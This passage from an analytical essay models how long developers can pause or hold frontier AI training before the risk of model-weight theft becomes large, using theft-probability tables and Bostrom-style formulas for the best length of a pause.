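Developers have announced only short pauses so far. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it had halted reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for a model it planned to deploy. According to *The Price of Safety Claims* (2026), this pause was to last two weeks, while the company's largest planned training run remained paused. The developer still has to guard the partly trained weights during a training pause, though such a pause is not quite a hold. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had decided to shelve the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which is closer to a hold.

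The proposed holds are longer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has spoken of an "extra year or two". *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a race in which the follower is six months behind. In this model, the leader can pause alone for about 12 months before the follower overtakes it, and the two can pause together for 24 or 36 months if both comply.

The longest proposed halts have no fixed length. *Mitigating pause failures*, by the campaign group PauseAI, proposes a pause "of indeterminate length". Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone, want a treaty of unlimited duration.

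The table applies both security targets to these lengths, assuming a constant hazard. Twenty years stands in for a halt with no end date.

| Length | Example | Theft probability, two-month target | Theft probability, two-year target | Monthly theft chance within a 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | OpenAI's August pause | 1.2% | 0.2–0.4% | 20.5% |
| One year | Leader pausing alone | 26.5% | 5.1–10.6% | 0.87% |
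| Two years | Shorter joint pause | 46.0% | 10–20% | 0.44% |
| Three years | Longer joint pause | 60.3% | 14.6–28.4% | 0.29% |
| Twenty years | Halt without an end date | 99.8% | 65.1–89.3% | 0.04% |

Security that would be hopeless over several years is good enough for a two-week pause. Over twenty years, theft is more likely than not even under the better of the two targets. A very long halt would need either a hazard that keeps falling steeply or the deletion of the most dangerous models. Deletion is compatible with a halt on training new models, which doesn't by itself require anyone to keep the old weights.

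Theft can also shorten a leader's pause. Bostrom describes a front-runner that uses its lead to take extra precautions, pausing until a competitor catches up. He thinks the current lead is only a few months. A competitor that steals the held model catches up at once. A leader that only just meets Dean's target can expect to keep exclusive control for an average of 10.3 months of a planned 12-month pause, 23.5 months of a three-year hold, and 30.6 months of a five-year hold. Extending the hold from three years to five therefore adds only about seven months of exclusive control.

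### State risks, step risks and the best length of a pause

Theft during a hold is what Bostrom calls a state risk. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* defines this as a risk that comes from being in a certain state and builds up with the time spent there, like the risk of an asteroid strike. A step risk comes from moving to a new state, and its size doesn't generally depend on how long the move takes. Releasing a powerful new model and transferring the weights to a vault are both step risks. A developer that pauses accepts more state risk, including theft, in the hope of making a later step safer.

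*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) puts this trade-off into a formula. During a pause, the step hazard stops and only the state hazard remains. It starts at w per month and falls as safety research adds knowledge at a rate of m per month. A pause of δ months then adds

exposure = w × (1 − exp(−m × δ)) / m

For example, with w at 0.5% and m at 0.05, a 12-month pause adds 0.045 to the cumulative hazard and a 36-month pause adds 0.083. At these values, the total can never exceed 0.10, however long the pause. If research achieves nothing, the exposure is w × δ, which is 0.06 for the 12-month pause and 0.18 for the 36-month pause.

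Theft doesn't fit this pattern well, because learning how to make a model behave safely does nothing to protect its weights. An analyst could add a separate theft term whose monthly rate falls only if the developer's security improves. At a constant rate of 0.29% a month, that term would be 0.035 after 12 months and 0.105 after 36, and it would keep growing after the other exposure had levelled off. Before adding the theft term to the other exposure, the analyst would have to multiply it by the chance that a theft leads to the kind of disaster covered by the rest of the hazard model.

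Bostrom models the best time to launch superintelligence, counting ordinary deaths and delayed benefits as the downsides of waiting. He often finds that once the system exists, it is best to pause for months or a few years, because researchers can make safety progress fastest when they first have the real system to study. He also finds that the best pause would be somewhat shorter if the world's death rate doubled once the system existed.

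His simplest formula for the best wait, in years, has no theft term, but it is easy to add one:

best wait = (1 / r) × ln(p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁))

Here p₀ is the chance that launching today would kill everyone, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces that chance. Bostrom sets the yearly death rate at m₀ = 1/40 before a successful launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after it. If p₀ is 50% and safety work cuts it by 20% a year, the best wait is 7.3 years.

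Suppose that one theft in five would lead to a catastrophe that kills everyone. A theft rate of 0.10 per year then adds 0.02 to m₀, and the best wait falls to 5.0 years. If the developer instead limits the chance of theft to 10% over three years, the best wait is 6.3 years, so better security makes a longer wait worthwhile.

The one-in-five figure is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. If only one theft in fifty led to such a catastrophe, the best wait at a theft rate of 0.10 would be 7.0 years, almost the same as with no theft. Bostrom's calculation also considers only people alive today. Someone who gives weight to future generations would object less to a long wait but would count a catastrophic theft as a much greater loss.
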